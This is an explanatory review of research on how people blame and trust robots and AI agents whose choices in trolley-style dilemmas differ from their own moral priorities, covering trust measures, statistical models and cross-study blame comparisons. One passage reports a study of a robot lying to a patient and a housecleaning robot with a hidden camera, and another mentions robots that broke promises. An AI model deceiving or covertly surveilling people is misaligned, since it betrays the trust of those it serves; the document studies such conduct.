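# Moral disagreement between a person and an AI agent: what it shows about trust and perceived moral competence

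## What counts as moral disagreement with a machine, and how studies detect it

Researchers study moral disagreement between people and artificial agents in moral psychology and in human-robot interaction, the field concerned with how people respond to robots and work with them. An agent here is any robot, program or chatbot that makes or recommends a choice. Some choices require an agent to put one moral norm above another, and some people who watch or live with the result would have ranked the norms the other way. Researchers want to know whether those people blame the agent and whether they trust it less.

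Studies in this area often reuse a story that *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) used for the first comparison of people's moral judgments about human and robot agents. The story adapts the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In a coal mine, a repairman (for other participants, an advanced repair robot) is inspecting a rail switch and sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a massive wall and the four will die. If the agent diverts it onto a side rail, they will live, but the train will kill a single miner who is working there with a headset on and a noisy power tool. Participants learn what the agent decided and then judge the decision.

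In the case Malle and Scheutz describe in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, the agent at the switch can do nothing and let four people die, or act and sacrifice one person to save them. It has an obligation to save people in danger and is prohibited from harming an innocent person, but it cannot follow both norms. A situation in which following one norm requires breaking another is a norm conflict, and the norm a person puts first is that person's norm priority. A person morally disagrees with an agent when the person favours one option in a norm conflict and the agent chooses or recommends the other. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* notes that this is a problem for designers, because the agent has to break one of the norms and at least some people will therefore disapprove whatever it does.

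A person and a machine can disagree morally without either rejecting a norm. Someone who would not flip the switch may still care a great deal about the four miners. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, describe human norms as a flexible hierarchy in which each context slightly changes which norms matter more, so a norm's priority depends on both the person and the situation. For example, the same person might divert the train but refuse to kill one patient so that a surgeon can save five with the organs.

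Small changes to the story can matter. In the 2015 wording, the single miner's death was meant to read as a side effect of saving the others. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* so that the train slows down because it strikes the miner, which makes his death a means of saving the four. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) took the decision away from the robot in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*. In their version, the repairman has to decide, and he quickly asks a robot or human assistant for an opinion. A person can disagree with a robot's advice as well as with its actions, but when the robot only advises, a human still makes the decision that could lead to harm.

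### Errors, disputed facts and plain wrongs

A machine can do harm without any moral disagreement. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, separated errors from choices in a computer task that simulated a military mission. A partner, either a robot or a virtual human, led the way and warned participants of danger. After participants ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error repaired participants' view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining the choice repaired only their view of its ability. People evidently react differently to an unwelcome priority than to a missed threat, so a study that doesn't distinguish the two will average different reactions. The choice in this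 task amounts to moral disagreement only for participants who would have put safety first.

Verdicts can also depend on what people believe about the facts. A person who thinks the single miner will hear the train and jump clear may want it diverted for reasons unrelated to how they rank norms. The story rules this out by giving the miner a headset and stating what will happen on each track, but readers still fill gaps. Scheutz and Malle concede that the 2015 text was slightly ambiguous between the side-effect reading and the means reading, and they suspect that participants may have read it one way for the human agent and the other way for the robot. If so, two participants with the same norm priority could reach opposite verdicts because they had pictured different events.

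PsyPost's news report *Robots that lie* describes an experiment on robot deception. Participants disapproved most of a housecleaning robot with an undisclosed camera and approved most of a robot that lied to a patient, reasoning that the lie spared the patient unnecessary pain. The lie sets honesty against kindness, so a person who would put honesty first has a real disagreement with the robot and with the many people who side with it. Hardly anyone defends the hidden camera, so it mostly puts the robot at odds with everyone. The difference between the two cases is one of degree, since some participants suggested that the housecleaning robot might be filming for security.

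Kox and colleagues complain that in the few earlier studies of robots that lost trust through their conduct rather than their mistakes, the robots acted selfishly, chased money or broke promises to cooperate. Those studies measure how people react to a bad partner, not to a decent partner with other priorities. Studying reactions to the decent partner is probably more useful for understanding the machines that people will build.

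### Permissible, wrong and blameworthy

These studies usually ask participants to judge the act or the agent, not whether they disagreed with the robot, and the exact question matters. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the field, divides such judgments into four classes. Evaluations are simple verdicts of good or bad that people can make about anything, and their first signs appear within 300 to 600 milliseconds. Norm judgments concern whether an action is permissible, required or forbidden, usually an intentional action that nobody has yet performed. Wrongness judgments concern an intentional action that someone has already performed, and people consider the agent's mental states when making them. Blame is directed at the agent and comes in degrees. People use the most information when assigning it: whether the agent caused the outcome and meant to, what reasons it had, and whether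 it could and should have prevented what happened.

Malle illustrates the gap between permissibility and wrongness with a mine-type switch dilemma. Of the participants who judged the act in advance, 65% called diverting the train permissible. Among those who learned that the protagonist had diverted it, 49% called that wrong, more than the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible". Only 15% of those who learned that the protagonist had not diverted it called that wrong.

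As the same figures suggest, a person can think both options permissible and still favour diverting the train. A judgment of permissibility therefore does not reveal a norm priority, and a study that counted disagreement only when people called the agent's choice wrong would miss everyone who merely preferred the other option. Asking what the agent should do comes closer to revealing that priority.

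Malle cites several studies that cast doubt on these distinctions, since their ratings of wrong, impermissible and blameworthy were nearly the same. Malle replies that those studies asked only about actions already performed and used graded scales for judgments that people tend to make as a plain yes or no. The reply is reasonable, but it comes after the fact, and Malle agrees that a systematic comparison would be better than speculation. The case for separating blame from the other judgments is stronger. People's blame changes with the justifications they grant to a human or a machine, while their view of what the agent should do stays the same. Scheutz and Malle also draw on the philosopher Byron Williston's argument that an agent in a dilemma may act wrongly and yet deserve no blame.

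In the mine studies, Scheutz and Malle asked participants to mark the decision as "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", rate how much blame the agent deserved on a slider from 0 to 100, and explain each answer in writing. The explanations matter because some people reject the idea that a robot can meaningfully be blamed. In the advice study, 38.9% of the 370 participants who read about a robot did so, and Starr and colleagues left them out of the analysis. They also excluded a further 18% of the whole sample, who thought that giving advice deserves no blame or who divided the blame between adviser and repairman. Blame scores for robots therefore describe only people who are willing to blame a robot, a little over three fifths of those asked in that study.

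### Trust and moral competence

Blame attaches to one act. Trust looks ahead to the next one, and it has more than one part. The questionnaire behind much of this work is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, designed for robots but also recommend for trust between people. It has sixteen items in four groups of four. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists them:

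- Reliable: reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent.
- Capable: capable, skilled, competent, meticulous.
- Sincere: sincere, genuine, candid, authentic.
- Ethical: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity.

The reliable and capable items measure capacity trust, the expectation that the agent can do its job and will do it dependably. The sincere and ethical items measure moral trust, the expectation that the agent is honest, principled and well-meaning. A later version of the questionnaire adds a separate dimension for benevolence. In the mine study with an adviser, participants rated each item from 0 to 7, and Starr and colleagues averaged the ratings into a score for each kind of trust and one for trust in general.

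In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle report evidence that people distinguish between the components of trust. They tested this with 798 participants and four scenarios in which a robot's behaviour improved or worsened. The advice study is consistent with this finding, as robot advisers received less moral trust than human advisers but, overall, about as much capacity trust. However, the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, lists no reported test of the measure's validity, such as whether its scores predict what people go on to do.

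Kox and colleagues used a different scheme, taken from research on trust within organisations, that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability corresponds roughly to capacity trust, and the other two to moral trust. An agent counts as benevolent to the extent that its priorities seem to match one's own, and as having integrity to the extent that it follows principles one finds acceptable. Under these definitions, a moral disagreement lowers benevolence almost automatically, so an experiment that finds this effect is not very informative. Items such as "principled" or "sincere" are safer, because one can describe a political opponent as both.

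Trust is again different from perceived moral competence, which is how far people think that an agent knows the norms, can weigh them, and can judge, act and speak accordingly. Malle and Scheutz break moral competence into five elements:

1. a system of norms;
2. a moral vocabulary in which to represent those norms and talk about them;
3. moral cognition and affect, which is the ability to detect violations and judge them;
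4. moral decision making and action;
5. moral communication, which includes expressing criticism and offering justifications or apologies.

An agent can have some of these without the others. A security monitor might recognise theft reliably but be unable to plan its own conduct around norms. Malle and Scheutz also distinguish competence from "moral agency", a term that tends to bring in consciousness and free will. On their account, people need not settle whether a robot has either. They look for signs such as whether it knows which norms apply in which context, adjusts them when the context changes, and can prioritise them with some flexibility. Malle and Scheutz offer this framework as a list of what ordinary people expect of one another, and it is not an empirical finding.

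A robot that leaves the train on its track may have all five elements on the list but rank the two norms differently from the person watching. The person sees only the choice, so it is hard to tell whether the robot weighed four lives against the prohibition on killing or has no norm about saving lives at all. The word "competent" in the trust questionnaire does not help distinguish the two, because it is grouped with the items for general skill.

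### Asking people, or inferring from their values

To tell whether a participant disagrees with an agent, a researcher needs to know what the agent chose and what the participant favours. The researcher controls the agent's choice, and the simplest way to learn the participant's view is to ask. Starr and colleagues asked, "In this situation, what should the repairman's robot assistant advise?" Participants could answer that it should advise switching the train or advise not switching it. Comparing each participant's answer with the advice they had read shows whether they agreed with it.

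Asking people for their own judgment also has weaknesses. The question has to name the right actor, because a person might want a robot to divert the train but be reluctant to do it themselves or to demand it of a human repairman. Malle notes that "would you do it?" yields different patterns of answers from questions about what is permissible or what someone should do, so a study that compares participants' own choices with the robot's may record disagreements that do not exist. Participants who answer after learning what the agent did may already have moved towards or away from its choice, and those who answer beforehand may feel bound to defend what they said. A question with only two options also fails to distinguish people who are torn from people who are certain.

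A researcher can avoid the problem of timing by measuring values in advance, for instance with a questionnaire about how much people care for the greater good, and inferring from the score which option each participant would favour. The weakness of this method is the inference from score to choice. The philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues found that accepting harm to one person for the sake of several does not go together with an impartial concern for everyone's good. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) reviews and extends this work. In its data, the participants who judged it obligatory to make sacrifices for distant strangers were a different group from those who accepted sacrificing one person to save five. Someone who scores high on humanitarian concern may well refuse to divert the train, and a researcher relying on the questionnaire would then record a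 firm disagreement as an agreement.

### Estimating individual priorities with the CNIS Conflict model

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer went beyond a single question or a values score by building a statistical model, the CNIS Conflict model. It uses a person's decisions in many dilemmas to estimate how strongly that person adheres to each of two conflicting moral views. These are utilitarianism, here the view that one should bring about the best overall outcome, and deontology, the view that there are constraints on what one may do to a person, whatever the gain. The experiments involve no machines, and participants decide what is acceptable in cases about patients, vaccines or a sinking boat. But the model estimates which norm a person puts first, and a study of disagreement with a machine needs that estimate.

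One dilemma of the mine type cannot provide that estimate. A person who leaves the switch alone may respect the prohibition on killing or may be reluctant to intervene in anything, and a person who throws it may want to save lives or may mind killing less than most people do. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer therefore varied whether the benefit of the sacrifice was larger or smaller than its cost, and whether the participant would have to start the harmful action or could stop one that an assistant had already arranged. In half of the resulting conditions, norms and consequences favor the same choice. For example, both count against killing one person to spare others mild discomfort. In the other half, norms and consequences favor opposite choices.

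The model descends from an earlier one called CNI, after its three quantities. With probability C a person decides by consequences. Failing that, with probability N, the person decides by the norm. If neither happens the person guesses, with a bias I towards doing nothing. Consequences always win in this scheme when both considerations are present, so it has no room for anyone who feels torn. An intermediate version, CNIS, let participants skip a dilemma and added a probability S of skipping when they would otherwise guess. The Conflict model adds two more quantities, which apply only where norms and consequences pull apart. Con is the probability that the person notices the conflict, and Res is the probability that the person resolves it. A person who resolves it goes with consequences in a share C/(C+N) of cases and with the norm in the rest. A person who does not resolve it skips. The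 chance of a skip is therefore

Con × (1 − Res) + (1 − Con) × (1 − C) × (1 − N) × S

when the considerations conflict, and only (1 − C) × (1 − N) × S when they agree.

Some invented numbers may help. Suppose that for one person C is 0.3, N is 0.5, Con is 0.4, Res is 0.8 and S is 0.2. She notices the conflict in 40% of conflicting cases and settles it in 32%, going with consequences in 12% and with the norm in 20%. In the remaining 8% she skips. In the 60% where she notices no conflict, consequences decide 18%, the norm decides 21% and she guesses or skips in the last 21%. Altogether the norm guides her in 41% of conflicting cases and consequences in 30%, and she skips about 12% of them, against 7% where nothing conflicts. She leans towards the norm, but not very firmly. (The published model is more flexible than this sketch and lets C and N differ between conditions.)

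To obtain such estimates for real people, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer gave each participant twelve cases in one session and twelve a week later. In one session the harm was a means to saving others, and in the other it was a foreseeable side effect. The main analysis rests on the 787 people who completed both. These participants also saw fictitious fellow participants defend opposite answers and criticise each other, and had to decide which criticisms were compelling and whose work deserved approval, which on that platform determines who gets paid. From these verdicts the analysis sorted people into four classes:

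| Class | Share of participants | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 54.1% | rejects the sacrifice in both versions |
| Utilitarianism | 21.7% | accepts it in both versions |
| Altruism | 13.7% | leans to neither side, but holds that helping strangers at one's own cost is obligatory |
| Double effect | 10.4% | accepts the harm as a side effect, rejects it as a means |

The classes broadly fit the decisions. For example, people in the deontology class had the highest N, and the version of the model that included the classes fitted the data best. The fit was imperfect because the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect shifted the estimates of C and N in all four classes, although only the double-effect class had endorsed the idea that harm as a means is worse. People's stated principles therefore only partly match their verdicts on cases, which is one more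 reason to be careful with any method that infers a person's view of a particular case from their general principles.

A second experiment, with 1,013 participants, checked whether Con really captures a felt conflict. Con correlated modestly with how much more torn people said they felt in the conflicting cases, at 0.34 under instructions that encouraged skipping and 0.13 under instructions that discouraged it. In those cases, people skipped about 13% of the time when encouraged and 2% when discouraged. Most undecided people will therefore pick a side if an experimenter nudges them to, and a robot study that offers only two answers will count them as agreeing or disagreeing with the machine. Measuring Con would address this, but it takes two dozen dilemmas per person, which is a lot to add to an experiment that otherwise takes a few minutes.

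### What group averages hide

Many studies don't analyse whether each participant agreed with the machine. They randomly assign participants to read about one decision or the other and compare the average blame or trust each decision received. Scheutz and Malle analysed their data this way. So did Starr and colleagues, who asked participants what the assistant should advise but, in their published comparisons, grouped them by the advice they read rather than by whether they agreed with it. This method works well for finding out which decision is more popular, but poorly for finding out how disagreement affects blame or trust.

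Suppose, for example, that 65 of 100 participants favour diverting the train and 35 favour leaving it on its track. Suppose also that participants who agree with the agent give it an average trust score of 5.2 and those who disagree give it 4.0, whichever option they favour.

| | 65 who favour diverting | 35 who favour not diverting | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent diverts the train | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.78 |
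| Agent does not divert it | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.42 |

If the agent diverts the train, average trust is 0.65 × 5.2 + 0.35 × 4.0 = 4.78. If it does not, average trust is 0.35 × 5.2 + 0.65 × 4.0 = 4.42. A researcher who compares only these averages finds a difference of 0.36 and may conclude that the agent's choice hardly matters for trust. Yet under both decisions, participants who disagreed with the agent trusted it 1.2 points less than those who agreed. Most of this effect cancels out in the comparison because each average includes both people who agreed and people who disagreed.

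The more evenly people divide, the more the effect of disagreement cancels out in the averages. If d is the amount by which disagreement lowers trust and p is the share of people who favour diverting, the averages differ by d × (2p − 1), here 1.2 × 0.3. With an even split, they would be equal however large d was. Knowing p and the averages is not enough to calculate d, because the formula assumes that disagreement lowers trust equally on both sides and that the agent's choice has no other effect on trust. The averages in the table would also arise in a population where disagreement had no effect and everybody, including those who would rather leave the switch alone, gave 4.78 to an agent that diverts and 4.42 to one that does not.

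Separating the two cases requires the four inner cells of the table, so researchers must know which option each participant favours. An experimenter can randomise what the agent does but not what people believe, and those who favour diverting may differ from the others in age, religion or general liking for machines. Comparing cells across a row mixes any such differences with the effect of disagreement. Comparing cells down a column avoids this problem, because the participants favour the same option and were randomly assigned to an agent that chose it or to one that did not. If one choice also appeals to people regardless of which option they favour, the gap between the cells will be larger in one column and smaller in the other. If disagreement has the same effect in both columns, the average of the two gaps equals that effect.

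## The standards people apply to a machine's choice

People who would not divert the train themselves may still want a robot to do it, perhaps because they think a machine has no conscience to burden or that the mine bought the robot to prevent deaths. If the robot then leaves the switch alone, it does what these people would have done but not what they think a robot should do. A study of moral disagreement therefore has to state which of these two judgments is being compared with the robot's choice.

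Research on self-driving cars gave an early sign of such gaps. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers at all costs. Self-interest probably explains much of that gap. It plays no part in the mine story because no reader is on the train. Experiments with that story can therefore compare which norm people expect a human at the switch to prioritize with which norm they expect a machine to prioritize.

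### Similar norms, unequal blame

In 2015 Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They reported that people expected a robot more strongly than a human to make the sacrificial choice of diverting a train, harming one person to save more, and blamed the robot more for not doing so. Participants generally thought the human was permitted to divert the train, but they blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing.

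The difference in expectations has held up less well than the difference in blame. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed data from the 127 participants in the first experiment. Of those who read about the robot, 73.5% called diverting the train permissible, against 65.4% of those who read about the human. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample (p = 0.36), and Scheutz and Malle found no difference in norms when they repeated the experiment. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, put the question to 1,002 US adults, about a quarter of whom judged the repairman and another quarter the robot. In each group, 71.1% called diverting the train permissible, while 73.1% said the repairman should divert it and 78.7% said the robot should. The margin of error on that 5.6-point gap is about 7.5 points either way,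 so the results are compatible with a modest difference but not a large one.

Japan may be an exception. Komatsu and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the agent can stop the train by opening a chute, but a worker will fall through it and die. Among Japanese students, 50.6% permitted the robot to open the chute and 39.7% permitted the human to. In a US sample, the figures were 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted such a difference. On one theory, people in Japan are more reluctant to sacrifice someone because they tend to keep the same relationships for life, a reason that doesn't apply to a robot. Their other experiment, which used the switch, supported the prediction less well. The robot's advantage was 9.9 points in Japan, not much more than the 8.1 points in the original American data.

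Each participant judged only one agent, so similar percentages for robots and humans do not show that each person applies the same standard to both. Chen and Xie's 71.1% for both would also arise if a tenth of the population permitted only the robot to divert the train and another tenth permitted only the human. A difference between groups shows only the minimum share of people who apply two standards. If the Japanese chute figures are accurate, at least one person in ten does. To find the true share, researchers would have to ask the same people about both agents, but some would then notice the comparison and try to be consistent.

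Blame has been more stable across countries. Komatsu and colleagues asked about permissibility before they revealed the agent's decision, and about blame afterwards. In the switch case, 503 Japanese adults blamed the robot and the human about equally for diverting the train, but blamed the robot more for leaving it on its track (30.4 points out of 100, compared with 22.0 for the human). In the chute case, Japanese and American participants together gave the robot 23.7 points for refraining and the human 14.3, while blame for intervening hardly differed. The gap did not differ reliably between the countries, although it was not statistically significant among the Americans alone. Across US studies with more than 3,000 participants, Scheutz and Malle put the average size of the pattern at a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. Chen and Xie report that Malle's group concluded in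 2025, from thirteen studies, that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas but blame humans less for choosing inaction.

In the chute case, some participants said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had refrained. They blamed the robot just under 17 points more than the human, nearly twice the gap in the whole sample. Komatsu and colleagues treat these participants as people who saw the refusal as a violation. Someone who calls an option permissible need not favour it, but the two usually go together. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 626 of the 669 people who called diverting the train permissible also thought that the agent should do it. Calling it impermissible was a less reliable sign of opposing it, since 89 of the 333 people who did so thought the agent should do it anyway. The extra blame for robots is therefore probably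 largest among people who disagree with them, and a comparison of whole groups understates that extra blame.

### Appearance, wording and people who will not blame a robot

The 2015 text described only "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", so readers had to imagine what it looked like. In 2016 Malle and Scheutz added drawings of four agents: a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot, and a stationary AI that watches the mine through cameras. In the first of three experiments, with 633 participants, people blamed the human far more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone (47.9 against 27.8). They blamed the mechanical robot somewhat more for leaving it alone than for diverting it (31.4 against 24.0). The humanoid robot had the same text as the mechanical one, but people judged it much as they judged the human, blaming it 10.3 points more for diverting the train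 than for leaving it alone.

This finding supports only tentative conclusions. The direct contrast between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). A second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the difference between the mechanical robot and the human. A third, with 423 participants and the chute story, found it again, though only weakly in the illustrated version (p = 0.08). The difference between human and robot also disappeared when the first experiment's text had the agent direct the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it "onto the side rail".

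Participants distributed blame for the AI's choices as they did for the human's, even though the AI looked least like a person. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people have no mental picture of "an AI" and fall back on a general sense of what would be right. If so, results about robots may not carry over to chatbots, which, like that AI, have no body.

In 2016 the human and the mechanical robot differed mostly in blame for acting, while Komatsu and colleagues found a difference only for refraining. Part of the reason is probably that the 2016 averages include participants who refused to blame a machine at all, whereas Komatsu and colleagues left such people out. In the first 2016 experiment, 35.5% of those who read about an artificial agent refused, often by setting the slider to zero. If everyone who refused gave a zero, the remaining participants would have given the mechanical robot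 about 37 points for diverting the train and 49 for leaving it alone. The larger gap to the human would then be in blame for refraining, as in Japan.

Only people who read about a robot were excluded, so the study compares everyone who read about a human with those most willing to blame a machine. This could inflate blame for robots in general, but it would not easily explain why robots receive extra blame for refraining and not for acting.

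### When innocence counts for more than numbers

In the mine, an agent that refuses the sacrifice also does nothing. Greater blame for a robot that refuses could therefore come from a demand that robots save the most lives, or from impatience with a robot that does nothing. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, removed the option of doing nothing. In the story, two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water and drift apart. A lifeguard, either a human or a robot, has time to rescue only the pair or the fisherman.

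The research consisted of seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a survey on the Finnish public broadcaster's website that drew about 19,000 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their approval of the decision from 1 to 7. They approved of the robot about one point more when it rescued the fisherman than when it rescued the pair, which runs against the view that people want robots to save as many lives as possible. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and not statistically significant.

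In the survey, which asked only about a robot, acceptability ratings depended heavily on whether drunkenness had caused the crash. Respondents rated rescuing the fisherman 6.32 out of 7 on average, and rescuing the drunken pair 2.94. When a motor failure had caused the crash, the averages were 4.93 for the fisherman and 5.10 for the pair. Saving two people instead of one raised the average by only 0.17 points, although everyone answered the questions in the same order, which may have weakened the effect.

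Later experiments varied guilt and numbers separately. In one, Sundvall and colleagues told half the participants that the fisherman was drunk and the two boaters were sober. The least acceptable decision was for a humanoid robot to rescue the drunk fisherman while the boaters drowned, which participants rated 0.69 points below the same decision by a human. In another experiment, both parties were equally guilty or equally innocent, and this time participants did care about numbers. They rated the robot half a point below the human for rescuing one person instead of two, but about the same as the human for rescuing two. When Sundvall and colleagues pooled the experiments, robots were rated lower than humans for rescuing the guilty (by 0.29 standard deviations) but not reliably lower for rescuing the innocent.

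Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot's bad decisions more harshly than a human's, but judge their good decisions about the same. On this reading, people rank the options in much the same order whether a robot or a human is choosing. This fits the switch case, where most people want the train diverted and a robot gets more blame than a human for not diverting it.

This account fits the chute case badly. Participants blamed intervening more than twice as much as refraining, yet they gave the robot extra blame only for refraining. The account also depends on knowing beforehand which norm people will consider most important. Sundvall and colleagues expected participants to object most when one drunken fisherman was rescued over two equally drunken boaters, but participants objected more when everyone was sober.

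### Trolleys, footbridges and life support

Zhang and colleagues found a third pattern. In their first experiment, 195 students read the standard trolley story with either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" at the switch. They gave the program 44.0 points of blame and the worker 31.6, and whether the agent had diverted the trolley made no reliable difference. They did not judge the program's choice less permissible or more wrong than the worker's. This looks more like the general aversion that Bigman and Gray report in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* than like people ranking norms differently for machines.

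The second experiment, with 194 students, used the footbridge dilemma, in which the agent can save five people only by pushing someone into the trolley's path. Participants blamed the agent more for pushing than for not pushing, and they blamed the human and the program about equally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people reflect calmly on the switch dilemma and so can consider who should be deciding, whereas in the footbridge dilemma they react emotionally to the push itself. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and they measured neither reflection nor emotion. Participants also had to imagine how a program would push a person off a bridge.

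A third experiment gave both dilemmas to 236 students, and the program no longer received reliably more blame overall than the human. In the trolley case, the averages resembled those of 2015. Participants blamed the worker more for diverting the trolley than for refraining and blamed the program equally for both, but this difference between the agents was not statistically significant. The table lists these scores beside the earlier ones.

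| Average blame, 0 to 100 | Human acts | Machine acts | Human refrains | Machine refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, switch, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, Japan and US | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, first experiment, trolley | 31.4 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 41.6 |
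| Zhang and colleagues, third experiment, trolley | 47.7 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 44.4 |

In every row, people blame the machine more than the human for refraining, though only slightly more in the first. For acting, they blame the machine much less than the human in the first row, much more in another, and about the same in the rest. If people want machines to be utilitarian, as is commonly claimed, we would expect them to blame a machine less than a human for making the sacrifice, but only the first row clearly shows this.

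Eight experiments on end-of-life care, published in 2025 and involving 5,837 people in total, found that participants approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's. This held whether the AI made the final decision or only recommended it. The difference disappeared when the doctors kept life support going, so a general impatience with machines that do nothing would not explain the results.

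In active euthanasia, the doctor gives a lethal injection or removes a respirator because the patient demands it. The difference disappeared here too, even though one might expect people to object most to a machine that kills directly. A plausible reason is that the patient has already decided which norm comes first, so the machine is carrying out the patient's priority rather than imposing its own. This contrast is useful for studying moral disagreement because a machine can bring about the same death with or without having made the moral choice.

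### Why people judge the machine differently

Komatsu and colleagues suspect that the blame gap has more to do with humans than with robots. Readers can imagine a repairman who cannot bring himself to kill, and so they excuse him. They find it harder to imagine a robot's reasons for holding back. The answers that Chen and Xie's participants wrote are consistent with this. The difference between killing someone and letting someone die was a theme in 14.2% of answers about the repairman and 7.2% of answers about the robot. (A language model sorted the answers, and Chen and Xie treat the counts as tentative.)

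A military experiment by Malle's group, summarised by Sundvall and colleagues, may also be relevant. Participants blamed a human pilot more for disobeying an order to launch a missile strike than for obeying it, but blamed an AI equally for both. Perhaps people accept obeying orders as an excuse for a human but not for a machine. This explanation is attractive because it covers both stories, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would vary how easily participants can imagine the agent's reasons and measure whether the blame gap changes.

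Another explanation starts from the kind of mind people attribute to the agent. Psychologists often distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, varied the two independently. They described a character called Alice either as a human or as one of four machines, with high or low agency and high or low experience. The 625 participants whose answers they kept then rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional Alice's actions were in nine scenarios. With each rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and with W for wrongness, H for harm and I for intention, the fitted equations were:

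- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

For an action with a harm rating of 0.8, the equations give a wrongness of 0.32 for the human and 0.47 for the machine if the action is a pure accident (I = 0). If it is fully intentional (I = 1), they give 0.88 and 0.81. People thus judge a machine's accidents more harshly than a human's and give its intentions less weight. When participants attributed more agency to the machine, they judged it more like the human, but attributing more experience to it had no such effect.

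In most of the scenarios, Alice makes a mistake or behaves badly, such as by digging up a grave without noticing it, plagiarising song lyrics, or paying women less, rather than facing a conflict between norms. The closest to a dilemma is a tsunami scenario in which she must choose between saving half a town for certain and a 50% chance of saving everyone, and even that is mainly a choice about risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat a machine's mistakes and misconduct than of how they treat its priorities.

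Other results make it doubtful that perceived agency accounts for the blame gap. Komatsu and colleagues found that their Japanese participants credited robots in general with more agency and more experience than the Americans did. If a more capable mind earned a robot the leniency people show to humans, the gap should have been smaller in Japan, but it was if anything larger. (Their scale for agency was not very reliable, so this is only suggestive.)

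In the rescue experiments, too, a more human-like mind did not make people judge a machine more leniently. Sundvall and colleagues compared a flying drone that followed its programming with an android that thought for itself. Participants judged the android more harshly than the other agents for rescuing the drunken pair. When the experimenters swapped the descriptions, so that the drone could think and the android could not, participants rated both machines lower for that choice. Either a human-like mind or a human-like body seems to be enough to make people stricter. This contradicts the 2016 finding that people treat a humanoid robot much like a human. The studies used different stories, drawings and questions, and no single experiment has yet shown which of these differences matters.

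The end-of-life experiments suggest two more causes. People approved less of the AI doctor partly because they thought it was less competent and partly because they felt it could not explain its decisions well. Doubt about competence is not a moral objection, so some of what looks like a stricter moral standard for machines is doubt about whether they have the facts right.

### Separate standards, or visible engineers?

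Kneer and Viehoff (2025) use the term "agent-type value fork" for cases where people think that a machine and a human in the same situation ought to choose differently. In such cases, a machine that copied the right human choice would disappoint the people it was meant to satisfy. According to Chen and Xie, research on these forks challenges an assumption designers often make, that a machine should do what a human ought to do in its place.

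Kneer and Viehoff found that, when scarce resources had to be allocated, people more often said the choice should be a fair distribution rather than the one that does the most good in total if an AI was choosing than if a human was. This is almost the reverse of the 2015 claim that people expect robots to maximise lives saved. Kneer and Viehoff also argue that people are unlikely to hold an AI and a human to different standards in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, because most people already favour the sacrifice whoever makes it.

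Chen and Xie dispute a premise behind the fork, that people can evaluate a machine's conduct apart from the human decisions that shaped it. They suggest that the fork may appear only because the stories omit those decisions. Their experiment added two versions of the mine story to those about the repairman and the robot. In one, participants judged a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, and in the other, they judged the engineers for programming it.

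| Agent under judgment | Diverting is permissible | Agent should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers reduced support for the sacrifice. Support for diverting the train was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot, and 13.4 points lower for the engineers, than for the robot described without engineers. On the question of what the agent should do, neither differed significantly from the repairman. Chen and Xie describe people as markedly stricter once they see human design, but the evidence for this is stronger in the comparison with the robot described without engineers than in the comparison with the repairman. In all four versions, at least about two thirds of participants still wanted the train diverted.

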